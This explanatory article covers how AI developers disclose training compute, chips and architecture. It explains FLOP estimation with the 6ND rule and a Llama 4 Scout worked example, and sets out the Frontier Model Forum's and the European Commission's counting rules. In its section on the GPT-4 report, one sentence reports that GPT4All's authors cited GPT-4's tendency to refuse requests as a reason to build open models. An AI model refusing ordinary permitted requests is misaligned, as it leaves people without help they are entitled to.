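# Disclosing the training compute, hardware and architecture of large AI models

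## What developers can disclose about how a model was trained

Training disclosure is the information a developer releases about how it built an AI model: the design, the amount of data and computation, the chips, and the time, energy and money used. Some developers of large models publish nearly everything, including code, while others publish only test results and a safety assessment. Two developers may also use the same word for figures that count different things, so anyone preparing or judging a disclosure needs to understand the terms first.

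### Training and its units

A large language model is a program that computes what is likely to follow any given text. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most people also call these weights, although the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) treats weights as only some of the parameters. The difference rarely matters for the total a developer reports.

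Training starts from parameters with more or less arbitrary values. The developer's software feeds the model a passage, compares the model's prediction at each point with the text that follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with further passages until the data or the budget runs out.

The text enters the model as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. USCC gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". The model's architecture determines how many layers of processing it has, how wide they are and how information passes between them. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that transformers have an "attention" mechanism, which gives more weight to the most relevant parts of the input. Some transformers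 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. These models have both a total and an active parameter count, and disclosing one number is of little use unless the developer says which count it is.

A small company trains Pebble, a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens. The training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb, still used in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), estimates six operations per active parameter per token. For Pebble, that comes to 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If Pebble were a mixture-of-experts model with only 200 million active parameters, the total would be a fifth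 of that.

FLOP per second measures speed, but people often confuse it with the amount of computation, which is measured in FLOP. The company rents eight GPUs, the type of chip most developers use for training, and each can perform at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, Pebble's run achieves 40% of that maximum, a share called the utilisation. At that rate, one chip would need 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours, and eight chips need a little over ten hours. Either way, the company uses about 83 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

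Published documents use the notation inconsistently. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, uses "flops" for a total number of operations. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) uses "FLOPS" for the speed of a chip and gives totals in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so Pebble took about 1.4 of them. "Compute" on its own is even more ambiguous because it can also mean a processor's speed or the hardware itself, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

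Before settling on Pebble's design, the company tried several smaller versions, and one full-size attempt crashed halfway. Suppose all this took another 100 GPU-hours. The final training run is the training that produced the released model, so its figure of 83 GPU-hours excludes those 100. The figure is accurate, but a reader who takes it for the total compute used to develop Pebble misses more than half.

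The final run may have several stages. After pretraining on a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune the model on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* gives a separate compute formula for each stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from what happens after pretraining and from extra computation when people use the model. A compute figure for pretraining alone therefore omits more of what makes a model capable than it did in 2020.

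### The details and the documents

Pebble's full disclosure would fit on half a page. The energy and cost entries assume that each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, and rents for $3 an hour.

| Detail | Entry for Pebble | Where such a figure usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer, 24 layers, all parameters active | Technical report; configuration files, if the weights are public |
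| Size | 1 billion parameters | Technical report, model card |
| Amount of data | 20 billion tokens | Technical report, model card |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Technical report, sometimes in an appendix |
| Chips | 8 GPUs, with maker and type | Technical report, model card |
| Duration | 10.4 hours, or 83 GPU-hours | Technical report, model card |
| Energy | 83 kilowatt-hours | Model card, environmental statement |
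| Cost | $250 | Technical report, if anywhere |

Anyone who knows the GPU-hours, chip type and utilisation can calculate the training FLOP, so a developer that withholds one entry may still reveal it by disclosing the others.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has a longer list. It is the latest edition of an academic index that scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no disclosure indicators. Its indicators also include the compute used for experiments, the owner of the computers, carbon emissions and water use. Another indicator, compute allocation, covers how a developer divides its computing power among training, research, safety work and serving customers, which concerns the company more than any single model such as Pebble.

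Most of this information appears in technical reports, model cards and system cards. A technical report describes how the developer built the model, often in the form of a research paper, and is the natural place to disclose architecture and compute. A model card is a short fact sheet. A system card describes safety tests and the measures the developer took in response, and even a long one may well omit the number of chips. Developers also publish information in launch announcements, on web pages for individual models, and in the files in the online repositories from which people download a model.

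The facts about one model are often scattered across several sources. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) had to combine model cards, repository documentation and papers to estimate training compute for large numbers of language models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, used the technical report as its main source and turned to model cards, repositories, dataset documentation and released code for what the report lacked. Anyone who judges a disclosure should check these other sources before concluding that a figure is missing. Developers can make that search unnecessary by putting the figures in one place.

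### Who receives the information

A developer can publish a figure, which makes it available to everyone, including competitors. It can also give the figure to a regulator, where a law requires that, or to a customer under a contract, and the public may then learn nothing. The choice matters because people need the information for different purposes. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists businesses that build on a model, academics who study it, policymakers, and consumers who want to understand its limits or seek redress. A confidential filing serves policymakers but does not help a researcher who wants to know why one model outperforms another, so a statement that a company "has disclosed" its training compute is incomplete unless it identifies the recipient.

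Transparency is also different from openness, though people often confuse the two. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. From these files, an outsider can count the parameters and reconstruct most of the architecture, but can't tell how many tokens the developer used, on which chips, for how long or after how many failed attempts. The outsider depends on the developer to disclose those details, just as with a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's or a partner's service. Wan and colleagues found that some companies that develop open-weight models are very transparent and others are rather opaque.

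Developers can also disclose how a model was trained without releasing its weights. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, yet it published more about that model's training than many developers publish about models whose weights they release. Only a fully open model provides both, because it comes with its weights, training data, code and training records. "Open source" should mean something close to this, and USCC reserves the term for models whose code, weights and training data are all public, but companies often use it when only the weights are public.

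### From model cards to the GPT-4 report

The model card is the oldest of the three documents in its present form. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. Their concern was unequal performance. Researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no document where they could look this up. Of the nine sections they suggested, one covers basic facts such as the type of model and the training algorithm, and another covers the training data, though they accepted that a developer might be unable to provide this. None of the prompts mentions compute, chips, training time or energy, so a model card without a compute figure still follows the original format. Mitchell and colleagues added that the card should not force a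 company to reveal proprietary training techniques.

Compute figures came from a different tradition, the research paper. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, Brown and colleagues listed eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the number of layers, their width and the main training settings for each. They stated that every version was trained on 300 billion tokens and broke the data down by source, with 60% of the training mix being filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also named the chip, Nvidia's V100, and the owner of the cluster, Microsoft. In an appendix, they calculated the compute by the same rule as for Pebble. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest version, with 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2,600 times Pebble's total. They noted that this calculation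 leaves out the attention operation, which they put at typically less than 10% of the total.

Even this paper omits the number of chips and the length of the run, so a reader can calculate the number of arithmetic operations used in training but not the GPU-hours.

By 2022, Google and DeepMind had also disclosed enough for their models to be compared with OpenAI's. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) includes a table of parameters, training tokens and FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla 70 billion, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about four times as many tokens, so the two used nearly equal compute, 5.46 × 10²³ and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP.

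OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, describes GPT-4 as a transformer pretrained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", the construction of the dataset or the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models, and said it planned to share more with additional third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of transparency. The report does plot performance against training compute, to show that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. Because the scale sets GPT-4's own compute at 1, readers can see how many times less compute the smaller models took but can't recover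 the absolute amount for any of the models.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the secrecy was mainly about competition, but that safety would become a more important reason as models became more capable, as Kahn reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says …* (2023), an article in Fortune. Kahn reports that OpenAI also withheld the number of chips and the carbon footprint, and quotes a technologist who joked that the company had shut the "open" in its name.

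People treat this report as a turning point for several reasons. OpenAI had published a table of its compute to three significant figures less than three years earlier, so the change was obvious. GPT-4 was also widely anticipated. Most importantly, OpenAI announced that it was withholding the numbers and gave a justification that any competitor could use, whereas others had simply left out one figure or another. Seven months later, Stanford HAI used GPT-4 as its example of an industry that was becoming less transparent. Some developers chose to be more open instead. *GPT4All* (2023), a paper on a family of freely available models, cites the missing details, restricted access to GPT-4 and the model's tendency to refuse requests as the reasons several groups started building open alternatives.

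"Turning point" overstates how sudden the change was. Kahn describes a company that had been moving away from its founding commitment to transparency for years, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) likewise dates the decline across the field to several years rather than to one release. OpenAI also still documents its models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that the later models have no single counterpart to the GPT-3 paper, and that the company publishes information about them across system cards, launch posts and model pages.

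## Calculating training compute in floating-point operations

A developer can calculate training compute from the model, using the number of parameters and training tokens, or from the hardware, using the number of chips, how long they ran and the speed they reached. The developer has all these numbers and can check one method against the other. Outsiders usually have to guess at least one of the numbers. In the hardware method, it is nearly always the utilisation, which is the share of the chips' peak speed reached during training.

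### Counting from the model

The rule of thumb from the Pebble example has a short form:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeated text each time it is processed.

The 6 comes from matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a transformer's arithmetic. A layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers has a million parameters, one for each pair of an input and an output. For every token, the chip multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to the running total for its output. That makes two operations per parameter, so the forward pass, which computes the prediction from the text, takes 2N operations per token.

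In the backward pass, the chip works from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it calculates how the error would change with each parameter, which shows how to adjust that parameter. It also calculates how the error would change with each of the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so that it can repeat the process there. Each of these two calculations takes as many operations as the forward pass through that layer. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per token, and the forward and backward passes together take 6N.

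*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide to training large models *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the general derivation. If X holds the inputs for T tokens and W holds the P × M parameters of a layer, calculating the output XW takes 2TPM operations. If G is the rate at which the error changes with the output, the chip then calculates XᵀG to find how the error changes with the parameters, and GWᵀ to find how it changes with the inputs. Each takes another 2TPM operations. The total is 6TPM, or six operations per parameter per token, since the layer has P × M parameters. Changing the parameters adds almost nothing per token, because developers usually add up the results for a large batch and then make one change, as *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. That paper is by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large database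 of AI models.

### When 6ND is wrong

The formula leaves out the part of the attention mechanism that compares each token with the others to weigh the relevant parts of a passage. These comparisons involve no parameters, so N does not account for them. The operations they require per token grow with the context, the amount of text the model processes at once. For a transformer of typical proportions, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the operations for these comparisons at T/(8W) of those for everything else, where T is the context length in tokens and W is the width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. At a width of 8,192, the comparisons add 12.5% to the operation count with a context of 8,192 tokens and double it with 65,536. With 262,144 tokens, they take four times as many operations as everything else.

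Leaving out the attention term made little difference in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which set out the rule. Its models were trained mostly on contexts of 1,024 tokens, and by the paper's formula, attention's comparisons between tokens added little compute for any model whose width was far above 85. The error can be small even for much larger models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recalculated the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mainly on contexts of about 8,000 tokens, with around 5% of the training on contexts of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed count 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. A developer that trains mostly on very long texts should add the attention term, because the error may not be small.

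Which parameters N includes also matters, mainly for small models. Every language model has an embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Looking up a row takes no arithmetic, but the output layer uses a table of the same size to turn the model's final numbers into a prediction, and this requires a matrix multiplication. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, whereas DeepMind's Chinchilla paper counted all parameters. If Pebble has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,800, its embedding table holds 90 million parameters, and leaving them out lowers the compute figure by 9%. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the difference is negligible. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the forward pass takes roughly 2N operations per token only when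 the model is large, or when the context and vocabulary are small.

Some kinds of training take more or fewer than six operations per parameter. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model while they train the rest. Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter, because the chip doesn't have to calculate how to adjust it. Image models built from convolutions apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so they need far more operations than their number of parameters suggests. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates the text it learns from, which adds at least one forward pass.

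### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method needs no information about the model:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

If the developer reports GPU-hours, that figure replaces the number of chips multiplied by the duration, and multiplying it by 3,600 converts it to GPU-seconds. The chip maker's datasheet lists the peak speed, which depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An Nvidia H100 can perform 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second in 16-bit formats and about twice as many in FP8, an 8-bit format.

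Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database, uses ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, as an example. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of training on V100 chips but did not report the number format or the utilisation. Epoch assumed a 16-bit format, with a peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 30%. This gives 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the true utilisation was 45%, the estimate is a third too low, and readers could not detect the error from OpenAI's figures.

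Utilisation is always well below 100% in large runs. Chips wait for data from their own memory and from each other, and some steps can't begin until others have finished. This is unavoidable with large models because they don't fit on one chip. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on a software library for training, a model's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, and the records that the training software keeps to adjust them take up another 4,860. Storing all of this takes at least 71 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which then have to exchange results constantly.

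Erben and colleagues give a typical utilisation range of 20% to 60%, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50%. The evidence behind such ranges is thin. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in its analysis of what drives the growth of training compute.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a paper on designing mixture-of-experts models for a given cluster, distinguishes two definitions of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations that the model mathematically requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones. Multiplying by hardware utilisation therefore gives a higher total. Developers commonly calculate model FLOP utilisation by dividing 6ND, or a more detailed version of it, by the number of operations the chips could have performed at full speed. Using that percentage in the hardware formula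 is circular because it returns the original count, so agreement between the two methods is not evidence that N or D is correct.

### Llama 4 Scout by both methods

Meta released Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in April 2025. The model card, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), gives every input for both calculations except the utilisation and the number format. It lists 17 billion active parameters out of 109 billion, about 40 trillion training tokens, and 5.0 million GPU-hours of pretraining on H100s.

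The training compute calculated from the model's size and training data is 6 × 17 × 10⁹ × 40 × 10¹², or about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware was used for 5.0 million GPU-hours, or 1.8 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds. At 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second, the chips would have performed 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they had run at full speed throughout. Dividing the first result by the second gives an implied utilisation of about 23%.

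That is within Erben and colleagues' range but below Epoch's. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 40% utilization would estimate 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.7 times the figure calculated from the parameters and tokens. This gap is somewhat larger than the average of about 1.4 times that Erben and colleagues report for 23 models with enough information for both methods.

Scout's mixture-of-experts design is probably one reason for the low figure, though other things could contribute. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that a mixture-of-experts model makes the chip read more parameters from memory and use each for fewer tokens. The Megatron Core paper adds that the total number of parameters, and so the number of chips needed to hold them, grows with the number of experts, while the arithmetic per token does not. The chips therefore spend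 more of their time communicating. The design can still save GPU-hours, which equal the required FLOP divided by the FLOP achieved per GPU-hour. A mixture-of-experts model that needs a third of a dense model's operations and achieves half the FLOP per GPU-hour uses two-thirds of the GPU-hours.

The design can't be the whole explanation, though. Meta's launch article, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports that Behemoth, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, was trained at 390 × 10¹² FLOP per second per chip, while Scout's figures imply 227 × 10¹². Behemoth has 17 times as many active parameters, so each chip does more arithmetic between exchanges of data, which may explain part of the difference.

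The chips probably also performed operations that 6ND doesn't count. Meta pretrained Scout with a context of 256,000 tokens, though it doesn't specify for how much of the data. At that length, the attention comparisons could add many operations. Llama 4 Maverick, Scout's sister model, provides weak evidence for this. It has the same number of active parameters, and its 22 trillion tokens and 2.38 million GPU-hours imply a utilisation of 26%, which is higher than Scout's. If the number of experts were the main cause of low utilisation, Maverick's should be lower, because it has 128 experts to Scout's 16. Something particular to Scout, such as the long context, would better explain the difference, although the rounding of the token counts could also produce it.

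Meta also used Behemoth as a teacher for the smaller models, which learned to match its predictions. For most of the data, Meta obtained these predictions while it trained Behemoth, but for some new data it had to run Behemoth separately. A forward pass through 288 billion active parameters takes 576 billion operations per token, over five times as many as training Scout on that token. If the GPU-hours on the card include these separate passes, running them on even a small share of the data would noticeably raise the total.

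Repeated calculations may also contribute. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them in the backward pass. How To Scale Your Model estimates that storing them would take about 84 terabytes for a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, processing 4 million tokens at a time. If Meta recalculated the entire forward pass, the chips performed eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and Scout's hardware utilisation was about 31%. Chip failures are a less likely cause. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed roughly every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

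The 23% is itself somewhat uncertain because the figures behind it are rounded. If "17 billion" means anything from 16.5 to 17.5 billion and "about 40 trillion" means anything from 35 to 45 trillion, the implied utilisation could be anywhere from 19% to 27%.

The biggest uncertainty is the number format. Meta describes FP8 as part of its approach to efficient training but names only Behemoth as a model it trained that way. If Scout was also trained in FP8, the correct peak is 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP per second and utilisation drops to about 11%. The estimate from parameters and tokens doesn't depend on the number format, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

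### Common mistakes

Most errors in published or quoted compute figures come from using a plausible number where the calculation needs a different one. The table shows the results of making several of these errors for Scout, whose correct value is 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rows on peak speed assume that Meta trained Scout in a 16-bit format at 23% utilisation.

| Mistake | Result for Scout | Size of the error |
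|---|---|---|
| Total instead of active parameters (109 billion for 17 billion) | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.4 times too high |
| No utilisation factor | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.4 times too high |
| FP8 peak for a 16-bit run (1,979 for 989 × 10¹²) | 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 times too high |
| Sparse 16-bit peak instead of dense (also 1,979 × 10¹²) | 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 times too high |
| Sparse FP8 peak for a dense 16-bit run (3,958 × 10¹²) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 times too high |
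| A multiplication and an addition counted as one operation | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Half the correct value |

The ratio of total to active parameters varies with the design. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones, so using the total instead of the active count makes the compute estimate more than 23 times too high.

Sparse peak speeds are easy to use by mistake because chip makers often print the larger number. They apply only when half of the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern that the chip can skip. The datasheet for the A100, the H100's predecessor, marks these speeds with an asterisk, and Epoch AI considers them relevant only for running a model, not for training it. Nearly all training is dense, so the dense peak is the right figure unless the developer states otherwise.

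Utilisation must also be measured against the same peak speed used in the calculation. A utilisation of 23% at the 16-bit peak and one of 11% at the FP8 peak describe the same run. Combining the FP8 peak with a typical utilisation of 40% would give Scout 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵, although the count from parameters and tokens is less than half the threshold.

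Confusing FLOP with FLOP per second produces impossible figures. A speed of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, for example, would require about four billion H100s running at full speed. Shazeer (2025), in a Google DeepMind keynote at the Hot Chips conference, calculates that training 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹¹ tokens takes 6 × 10²² operations, so a computer has to perform about 10¹⁷ operations per second to finish within a week. Allowing more time would lower the required speed but not the number of operations. Any figure followed by "FLOPS" or "FLOP/s" therefore needs checking against the number of parameters and tokens before it is quoted as an amount of compute.

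### The Frontier Model Forum's method

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that developers measure training compute by counting every numerical operation equally, whatever its format. An FP8 operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, even though it takes the chip about half the time. The Forum reasons that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Epoch AI makes no adjustment for format either, and Erben and colleagues agree that precision makes little difference to capability when the number of operations is the same.

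In BitNet, an experimental design with one-bit parameters, simple additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model. However, they get that number by comparing the energy used per operation, while the formula counts operations. The Forum's rule would not allow this reduction for BitNet.

The Forum accepts both ways of calculating the total. It considers the count from the architecture more precise and often preferable. It describes the alternative as multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak operations, which, taken literally, omits utilisation and gives Scout 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer shouldn't publish the result as its training compute, but can use it as an upper limit. The Forum proposes this method partly for initial assessments of which models need closer examination, and a model whose upper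 limit is below a threshold needs no further work.

Recalculating intermediate results doesn't count towards training compute, because it saves memory without making the model more capable. The formula 6ND leaves it out automatically, but anyone using the hardware method has to multiply by model FLOP utilisation to exclude it. The Forum also excludes discarded versions of a model and has rules for systems that combine several models.

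The Forum allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring embeddings and the small network that assigns tokens to experts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the plain 6ND formula differs from the detailed count by about 6%, so Meta would have needed to include attention to stay within the limit. Estimates based on an assumed utilisation are far too imprecise to meet it. A developer that wants to meet the limit should therefore count from the architecture or measure utilisation during the run.

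Erben and colleagues build on the Forum's rules but want developers to report both estimates to regulators, who would then use the geometric mean. If the estimates are 1.4 times apart, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one. An annex to the same study specifies the harmonic mean instead, which gives a slightly lower result. Asking for both estimates is sensible because a large gap can reveal an omission or a wrong peak speed. Averaging them is harder to justify, because when the developer knows N and D exactly and the hardware estimate is uncertain, the mean is less accurate than the better estimate.

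### How many significant figures to give

OpenAI's figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 is the correct result of the formula, but three significant figures are too many for a measure of the computation the chips performed. The formula omits attention, which Brown and colleagues put at up to about 10% of the compute, so the true number could be close to 3.5 × 10²³.

A developer can justify two significant figures if it counts from its own records and includes attention where it matters. Rounding to two figures changes a number by at most 5%, which matches the Forum's tolerance. One figure is enough if the developer relies on the plain formula or round inputs, or if an outsider assumes the utilisation. Epoch AI gives one figure for xAI's Grok 4, approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the label "Confident" in Epoch AI's database means only that the true value is probably within a factor of three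 of the estimate.

Reporting the formula and its inputs is more useful than giving the compute figure to another digit, because readers who prefer a different convention can then recalculate it. For Scout, a complete statement would be "about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, calculated as 6 × 17 billion active parameters × 40 trillion tokens, excluding attention and the teacher model".

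## Deciding which computation to count

The figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama 4 Scout excludes the compute used to train Behemoth, the larger model whose predictions Scout was trained to match. Meta's launch article says the Llama 4 models' training data contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth processed 30 trillion, its 288 billion active parameters required about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding this to Scout's own training gives 5.6 × 10²⁵, almost 14 times the smaller figure. Meta could truthfully report either number as Scout's training compute. More precise measurement wouldn't bring them closer, because the difference depends on whether Behemoth's training counts as part of making Scout.

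### The choices for one model

Pebble, the hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters, took 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to pretrain, and its developer could count only that. Suppose the developer then uses reinforcement learning, generating 4 billion tokens of answers with Pebble and training it once on all of them. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, so this stage adds 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the developer leaves out generation, its figure for this stage will be a quarter too low.

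Adding the two stages together also hides how much compute went into each. Epoch AI points out in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that training techniques differ in how much capability they produce from the same compute, with reasoning training as the main example. Two models with the same total may therefore differ a good deal in capability if one had far more reinforcement learning. Separate figures for each stage are more informative than the sum, and the developer needs them to calculate the sum anyway.

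Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, can take more computation than the training itself. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters wrote 10 billion tokens, and the company kept the best 2 billion as part of Pebble's 20 billion pretraining tokens. Generating all 10 billion took 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than Pebble's entire pretraining. The company could count all of that computation, only the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP used for the text it kept, or none of it, on the grounds that Pebble's own parameters weren't used to generate the text.

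The company had also trained the larger model on 200 billion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Whether to count this depends on what the reader wants to know. It should be included in the compute needed to produce a model like Pebble from nothing, since Pebble would be worse without the larger model's text. But the larger model may have helped to train ten others and may also serve customers. If the company adds the larger model's training to each model's figure, it counts the same operations repeatedly.

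A similar question arises when training starts from another developer's base model. If the company had downloaded such a model, of the same size and training, and continued training it on 2 billion tokens, its own chips would have performed only 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That figure would accurately describe the company's work but would be misleading about the model, because about nine-tenths of its training took place elsewhere.

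Lastly, the small trial versions and the full-size attempt that crashed used 100 GPU-hours in total, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP assuming the same utilisation as the final run.

| Computation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Reinforcement learning, including writing the answers | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Writing the synthetic data, including discarded text | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
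| Trial versions and the crashed run | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Training the larger model | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.25 × 10²² |

The last total is about a hundred times the first, a far bigger gap than a wrong guess about utilisation would produce.

### The European Commission's counting rules

Some duties under the EU's AI Act depend on training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which computation developers who sell models in the European Union should count. The guidelines, published in July 2025, don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that counts differently takes a risk.

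The Commission defines training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, it counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Developers must use the second definition, cumulative training compute, for models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most advanced models) and to check whether a model belongs in that category. Cumulative training compute includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Pebble's figure is 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP on the narrowest reading of the first definition, which counts pretraining and the training step of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP under the second.

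Most of that increase comes from the synthetic data. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the developer has to count the computation used to generate it, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100, because it couldn't have picked the 10 without generating the rest. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

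The cumulative figure also includes the compute used to train any existing parameters that the developer merged into the model or used as its starting point. A company that builds on a downloaded base model therefore can't report only the compute it used itself.

The Commission lets developers leave out several other kinds of computation:

- tests that don't improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
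- research that improves the model only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- the training of a parent model used in distillation, as Behemoth was for Scout
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory.

Pebble's trial versions fall under the second exemption. The crashed run probably does too, if the company restarted from scratch. If it resumed from saved parameters, the earlier computation counts because it contributed to the final model.

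For distillation, the exemption covers training the parent model, but the Commission doesn't specify whether to count the computation used to run a finished parent to obtain predictions for the smaller model. Under the general rule it should count, since it contributes to the smaller model's capabilities much as private synthetic data does. If Meta had run Behemoth separately on a tenth of Scout's 40 trillion tokens, that would have added 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and raised Scout's figure by more than half.

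The exemption for research is the most debatable. The Commission accepts that such research improves capabilities, but leaves it out because it does so indirectly, through people. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count all the technical costs and compute that a developer spends on developing a model, and warns that a narrow view could exclude activities integral to development. That objection is fair for a measure of effort or cost, but the Commission's choice is easier to apply when measuring what one model can do. A discovery made in one experiment may improve every model the company trains afterwards, and there is no obvious rule for dividing the experiment's compute among them.

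Developers may use any estimation method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, and they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. This margin is far looser than the 5% that the Frontier Model Forum allows for approximations, but the error can still exceed it when the counts from the model and the hardware differ by a factor of 1.4, the average gap that Erben and colleagues found. A developer that reports the higher count when the lower one is right is off by 29% of its estimate, just within the margin, while the opposite mistake gives an error of 40%, which is outside it.

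### When someone else modifies the model

The Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pretraining run. Everything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, so further training adds to the model's cumulative compute.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a third is about 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train all its parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens takes less than a thousandth of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes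 it as primarily forward-looking.

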